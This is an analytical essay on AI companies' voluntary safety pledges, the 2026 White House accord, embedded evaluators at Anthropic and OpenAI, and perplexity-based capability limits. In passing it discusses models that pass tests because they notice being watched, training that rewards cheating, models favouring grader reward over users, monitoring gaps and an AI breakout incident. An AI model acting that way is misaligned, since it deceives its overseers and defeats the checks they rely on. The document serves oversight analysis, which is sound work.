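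### The argument for changing it

Anthropic's main reason was that one company cannot make AI safe by pausing alone. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic's models added 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe and its rivals' models added 4, a pause would increase the total risk only if it raised the rivals' share by more than 1 point. Anthropic's argument depends on that effect being large. It might be, but nobody has measured it, and a company that wants to keep selling its models has an incentive to overestimate it.

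Anthropic gave other reasons that are easier to check. It had expected to use its thresholds to persuade governments and competitors that a danger had arrived, but the test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to show that it was high. A slower laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that the strongest security it had envisaged would probably require government help.

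In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi thought Anthropic was abandoning hard commitments and would now release a model whenever its own arguments seemed reasonable to it. He still preferred that it drop the commitments openly rather than break them quietly later. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing its reasons and keeping the old versions of the policy online. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, as any company is. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers was more critical, judging that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

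Anthropic said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while rivals continued. So it changed the promise before it had to keep it, and a scorer using the White House method would have found no breach. Outsiders can notice a missed deadline much more easily than a change to the deadline.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause, which, according to the Future of Life Institute, lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements in response to what competitors do. On this description, OpenAI starts with a requirement that it may relax if a rival behaves differently, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Companies rarely know enough about one another's unreleased models to be sure how careful their rivals are, and in those doubtful cases OpenAI's wording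 seems stricter. But the institute's reviewers found that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety, so the stricter wording may not restrain them much.

Other developers have also cited competition when they dropped a promise. In 2018, after its staff protested against a Pentagon contract, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google withdrew the pledge in early 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

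*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) treats such retreats as the predictable result of a race. In this preliminary model, two firms decide when to release a product that improves with time, and the first to release gets the larger share of the market. Suppose the product reaches 63 per cent of its possible quality after one year and 86 per cent after two, each year of waiting costs about 10 per cent of the profit, and the first firm gets 60 per cent of customers. A firm without a rival would release after about 2.4 years, at 91 per cent quality. With a rival, the first release comes after about nine months, at 51 per cent quality.

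Qi finds that a voluntary promise to wait can survive competitive pressure if it is public and rivals can detect a breach. Anthropic's policy was public, but no developer could see inside the others to detect a breach. Embedded evaluators might make that possible. Qi's model does not explain why Anthropic promised to pause at all, because the race was already under way in 2023. Anthropic says it expected other companies and governments to follow, which they did only in part.

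### Did the promises bring laws closer?

Ee and O'Brien's question from 2023, whether the White House promises would lead to regulation or block it, now has evidence on both sides.

Legislators borrowed from the companies' safety policies. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly like its own within months, and that the ideas in them informed the California and New York laws and the European code. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes company frameworks as a foundation for all three. California's disclosure law turned the main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, into a legal duty. Wildeford compares this to early aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later made them compulsory. He adds that a pledge can matter even without a new law, because courts judge negligence partly by what careful companies in the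 industry normally do. That protection is weaker if all the companies relax their standards together.

The evidence that voluntary promises delayed binding rules comes mostly from Congress, which has still passed no law on frontier safety. In 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in return for voluntary testing, so it at least hoped cooperation could replace regulation. The experiments on voluntary environmental programmes suggest this approach might have worked. Axios concluded in July 2026 that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable alternative. Yet the promises have outlasted some binding rules. The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which imposed legal duties, but nobody formally cancelled the White House commitments.

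The companies' voluntary promises seem to have influenced what state laws require much more than when they passed. The successful bills mostly required what companies already did, and none of the three state laws includes the strictest Seoul promise, not to develop or release a model whose risks the company cannot keep below its own limit. If the promises had done much to delay legislation, legislators would probably have cited them when voting against bills. Governor Newsom gave a different reason for vetoing SB 1047, and California, where most of the companies are based, then became the first state to pass a frontier AI law.

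## Evaluators, consultants and published measurements

In the three months after the pledges of September 2026, developers put them into written terms. They signed an accord with the White House, let evaluators and consultants into their offices, and published figures on how capable their models are. Outsiders can learn more from the terms than from the pledges, because the terms specify who pays, who may publish and what the company may redact.

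### The White House accord

The document that Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September has one page of text. It describes four layers of control and relies mostly on the first, in which companies are to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, with particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. An internal team checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of the board receives the reports.

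The accord's wording limits what an outside auditor can find. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. Suppose a company intends to check one in every hundred of its agents' sessions for signs of hacking. An auditor who confirms that it does so has done everything the accord calls for, although nobody has checked the other 99.

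It is also unclear how firmly the accord binds the companies. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the accord says only that companies "should" build the four layers. Near the end of the accord, however, the signatories say they are committed to the controls whether or not anyone requires them. Neither statement is enforceable. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and told reporters that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

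Two weeks earlier he had called the warnings about AI a hoax. His officials had also distrusted the best-qualified evaluators, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. Its supporters often want slower AI development. But more than seven in ten voters in a Quinnipiac University poll said they preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails, and the midterms were five weeks away. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to answer public concern while sidestepping new government rules. This is forestalling by a government as well as by the firms. The signatories did acknowledge that writing the steps into law over time might make sense.

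The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on some with a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a timetable for its technical controls. The minimum standards for those controls, which the auditor is supposed to check, are not due until 31 January. By then each company should also "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee, Stan reports.

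One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The task force can't fine anyone for missing a deadline, but Anthropic, at least, has reason to stay on good terms with it.

Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, sees a giant loophole in the accord's treatment of independent assessment and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). She is right that the accord has no rules about who may do the assessments, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and she would gain from strict ones.

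### A consultant and a nonprofit at Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack models to find their weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work.

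Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points to an admission in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Pollution auditors in Gujarat began reporting honestly under a similar system.

Accenture's consulting business may create a larger conflict of interest than its evaluation fee. It earns its revenue by helping companies and governments install AI, and in December 2025 it formed a joint business group with Anthropic to sell Claude to its corporate clients. A damning report on Claude would hurt Accenture's sales. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, argued in a public letter that an independent evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier developer, have other significant business with one, or accept payment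 that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition because of its joint business with Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* gives the conditions in full.

Accenture can, however, hire on a larger scale than any evaluation nonprofit can. Its deal with Anthropic is also not exclusive, so it may end up working inside several developers and learning to compare them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that both sides expect this.

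METR comes much closer to the letter's conditions. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and tools broadly like those its own risk assessment teams use. They may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic may remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may describe the kind of information removed and say whether it agrees with the removal.

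UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need permission. In October METR was the only organization in the highest tier, which implies that Accenture had not yet received the access Anthropic had promised it a month earlier.

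METR's critics are more troubled by its friendships than by its finances. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also houses some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people he was auditing would normally have to step aside. SE Gyges adds that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, which METR's reports can't change. The complaint about social ties could weaken as METR publishes more reports and readers see how hard they are on the company.

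### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations, and critics soon pointed out that none of them had that access.

Apollo Research, a nonprofit that studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It also plans a further test of the company's monitoring. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training, mainly to inform OpenAI's researchers.

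The terms differ, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes them most openly. Its staff get six weeks from early December. They can read the unedited reasoning that a handful of models write out as they work, along with selected tests, many transcripts and OpenAI's written safety arguments. OpenAI vets the staff and decides whether they may see more. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, and it may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the kind of model involved in the summer's breakout.

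Transluce says this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. It also won two useful rights. It will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and the unredacted report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Apollo can talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so a worried employee could hardly stay anonymous. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

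NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI has a fair point about security, because an evaluator with free access to every developer's systems would be an attractive target. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

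Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily picked credible assessors, but does not think it has kept Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord and left out the pledge of 12 September. If that is how OpenAI now sees it, the accord did some harm, because a company that had made a strong promise alone could point to a weak one made jointly and say it had complied. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

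OpenAI was still under pressure when it offered less than Altman had promised. California sued the company that same week, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that expects lawsuits may not want outsiders to read its staff's messages, since plaintiffs could request anything the outsiders wrote down.

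| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools like those of Anthropic's risk staff | Promised as comparable to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff |
| Pay | Its own funds | Anthropic pays | None for Transluce; METR takes no money from developers |
| Right to publish | Without approval | No agreed standard at the start | Yes, but nothing from Transluce on internal-only models |
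| Redaction | Limited kinds of information | No agreed standard at the start | Confidential information, on OpenAI's request |
| Duration | Ongoing | Five-year investment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | None |

### Why evaluators want to see the training

Outside testers used to get access to a model shortly before release, and they often had to rush. METR complained in 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's view that testing before release is not enough by itself.

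More testing time would help only a little if a model behaves well because it has noticed the test. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI found that models' awareness of evaluation affects how they act. Suppose one model in ten has learned to misbehave when it thinks nobody is watching, that such a model recognises the test and passes it nine times in ten, and that a sound model always passes. A clean result then lowers the chance that the model is a bad one only from 10 per cent to 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9 per cent.

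If the evaluator can also read the training records, and these would expose a bad model 70 per cent of the time, then clean records reduce the chance that the model is bad to 0.027 / 0.927, or about 3 per cent. The records help because the model had no chance to prepare them for an inspection. They might show, for example, that training first rewarded a model for cheating, then stopped rewarding only the obvious cheating.

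Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) applies this reasoning to each stage of a model's life. Apollo's team will examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' safeguards, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it in the models' written reasoning. An outsider with access only to the released product could attempt little beyond the tests.

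Amodei's essay made the same case, asking evaluators to examine "training pipelines and processes" as well as completed models. But an evaluator who sees everything is harder for the public to check, because much of the evidence that persuaded the evaluator has to stay secret.

### What METR has reported so far

METR published three pieces of work on Anthropic in October and November 2026, none of them by the six people with employee-like access. That embedded team does not appear to have issued a report by early December.

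On 20 October METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's 186-page August *Risk Report* (2026) that deals with misaligned models, meaning models whose aims conflict with those of the people using them. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably contain most of the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

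The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They thought this was mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

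An assurance that depends on a model's weakness lasts only until the company improves the model, which is what the company is trying to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2 per cent chance that a model is capable of catastrophic harm, a 20 per cent chance that it is misaligned, and a 50 per cent chance that monitoring would miss an attempt. Multiplied together, these give a risk of 0.2 per cent. If the next model is 80 per cent likely to be capable of such harm and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 8 per cent.

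METR released its second and third publications on 5 November, after a small team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team read internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included.

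That range is wide enough to matter for policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a serious threshold. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, close to that threshold. In the companion review, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

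METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check METR's conclusions for themselves. METR was free to give its overall conclusions and to list what it couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the danger METR described (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

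McCandlish's reason is respectable, but a company that simply wanted to protect its lead would give the same one. It is also broader than the grounds for redaction listed in the terms of 15 October, such as customer data and model architecture. The causes of a research speed-up don't obviously fall under those grounds, so a similar finding from the embedded team would be a good test of the terms.

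These reports show that METR will publish findings that embarrass the company it evaluates. NPR reports that the November findings led to calls for new regulation of AI that builds better AI. The findings may therefore have made a strict law more likely, which the forestalling models don't predict. Anthropic had warned investors of a similar risk but has kept inviting METR back, which counts in its favour.

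### Six people and a bank

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, though he would still rather have the arrangement than not.

Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins and found four. Six people each reading 50 transcripts a day would need 470 working days to read them all, and could read 3,000 in two working weeks. A random sample of 3,000 would almost certainly reveal a problem that occurred in one transcript in a hundred, but it would have only about an 8 per cent chance of including any of the four break-ins. Evaluators can do much better than random reading by using good software to pick out suspicious cases. Catastrophes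 are likely to start with rare events, so the quality of that software probably matters more than whether there are six evaluators or twelve.

The volume will also grow without any hiring. Thezvi's list of complaints against Anthropic includes that Claude now leads 26 per cent of the company's AI development tasks. Krell suggests checking whether the number of embedded evaluators rises with the models' abilities, which seems sensible. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat matter alongside access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)). Her company is in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

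Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work full time inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for daily work, since evaluators and examiners both sit among the staff, read internal documents and can ask questions before a problem becomes public.

METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, whereas American bank examiners have legal authority over the banks they inspect. They may look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Their agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its executives. The bank pays for this through compulsory fees and can't choose its examiners. It can sometimes change regulators by changing its legal form, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007. Many thought Countrywide's new regulator was gentler, and Congress later abolished that regulator.

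Having many examiners on site does not guarantee effective oversight, and neither does giving them authority. In 2012 the head of the agency that supervises national banks told the Senate that about 65 of its examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase. That was roughly one for every 4,000 employees, a much thinner presence than six people at Anthropic. The examiners did not prevent the bank's London office from losing about $6 billion on derivatives that year. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 supervisory warnings outstanding. Its supervisors had found many of the problems and had the power to act, but were slow to do so.

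METR has one advantage over bank examiners, which is that it publishes its conclusions while there is still time to argue about them. Examiners' findings are confidential, and the public usually learns of them only after a bank fails. METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but it can inform legislators, customers and investors who might. Confidentiality makes sense for bank examiners because they have powers of their own. An evaluator without such powers depends almost entirely on publicity, so redaction deserves more attention than headcount.

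### Limits measured by perplexity

Another kind of assurance doesn't require outsiders to visit developers. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity to measure the limits.

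Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time and records the probability it gave to each word that came next. Suppose the words in a four-word passage get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. If developers had to demonstrate safeguards before training any model with a perplexity below 3, the rule would cover the second model but not the first.

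A perplexity test takes little compute, gives a single number, and doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer was good. Developers have used it for years because models that predict text better have generally been more capable at other things. An outsider could run the test on text the developer had never seen, which would make it one of the few AI measurements that two competent evaluators should agree on. OpenAI published its models' perplexity over time, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign.

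Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity does not measure much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would lead them to use more reinforcement learning.

The last objection is the most serious. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to finish tasks, and can make it much better at writing software or running a long project without improving its guesses about the next word. Two models could both have a perplexity of 3 even if only one could do a week's engineering work. Developers who reached the limit would have a strong incentive to put their computing power into reinforcement learning, which the limit doesn't restrict. Apollo also worries about this kind of training, because its earlier work with OpenAI found that as it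 goes on, models can come to prefer what their grader rewards to what their users ask for.

A developer could easily game a perplexity limit by blurring its model's predictions before the test and reversing the blurring afterwards. If the model gave each right word a probability of 1/4 instead of 1/2, its perplexity would rise from 2 to 4, safely above the limit. Honest developers could also get different numbers for the same model. Models usually read text in pieces shorter than a word, and if one system splits every word in two, a perplexity of 4 per word becomes 2 per piece. An agreement would have to specify the text, the unit and who runs the test.

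None of these objections rules out limits altogether. Perplexity could be one of several measures, alongside scores on long tasks and the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. Using more measures would make the limits harder to game but give companies more to argue about. Someone would still have to check that the model a company tests is the one it is using, and embedded evaluators are the obvious people to do it.

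### Who can end each arrangement

The four questions asked at the start about the Illinois Act and Anthropic's policy give much the same answers for all these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a model | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Each company | Its auditor and board committee | The company | The company |
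| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic sets its safety policy; METR makes its own judgement | METR, then the public after redactions | Anthropic | Anthropic or METR |
| Accenture at Anthropic | No agreed standard yet | Accenture | Anthropic | Either company |
| Assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI agrees the scope with each one | Each assessor in part; a board committee sees Transluce's full report | OpenAI | OpenAI or the assessor, and the pilots soon expire |
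| Perplexity limits | Developers jointly, if they agree | Each developer, unless outsiders run the test | Each developer | Any developer |

The arrangements differ most in who sees the evidence, and METR sees much more of it at Anthropic than outsiders do under the other arrangements. In all of them, only the developer can stop a model.

The value of that evidence depends on who can end the arrangement. Anthropic will put up with a damaging report from METR if sending METR away would do more harm, through bad publicity, angry staff and suspicious legislators. If the report would do more harm than a dismissal, Anthropic would be tempted to narrow METR's access, redact more or end the arrangement. Invited evaluators are therefore most dependable when the news is moderately bad. Anthropic can strengthen the arrangement by making a dismissal more embarrassing, and it has done some of that by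 announcing the terms publicly. OpenAI's pilots are weaker here because they were always due to end, so OpenAI can decline to renew them without dismissing anyone.

A law changes this calculation without giving the evaluator any power over the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer that dismissed its licensed verifier would have to hire another, though it could look for a more lenient one.
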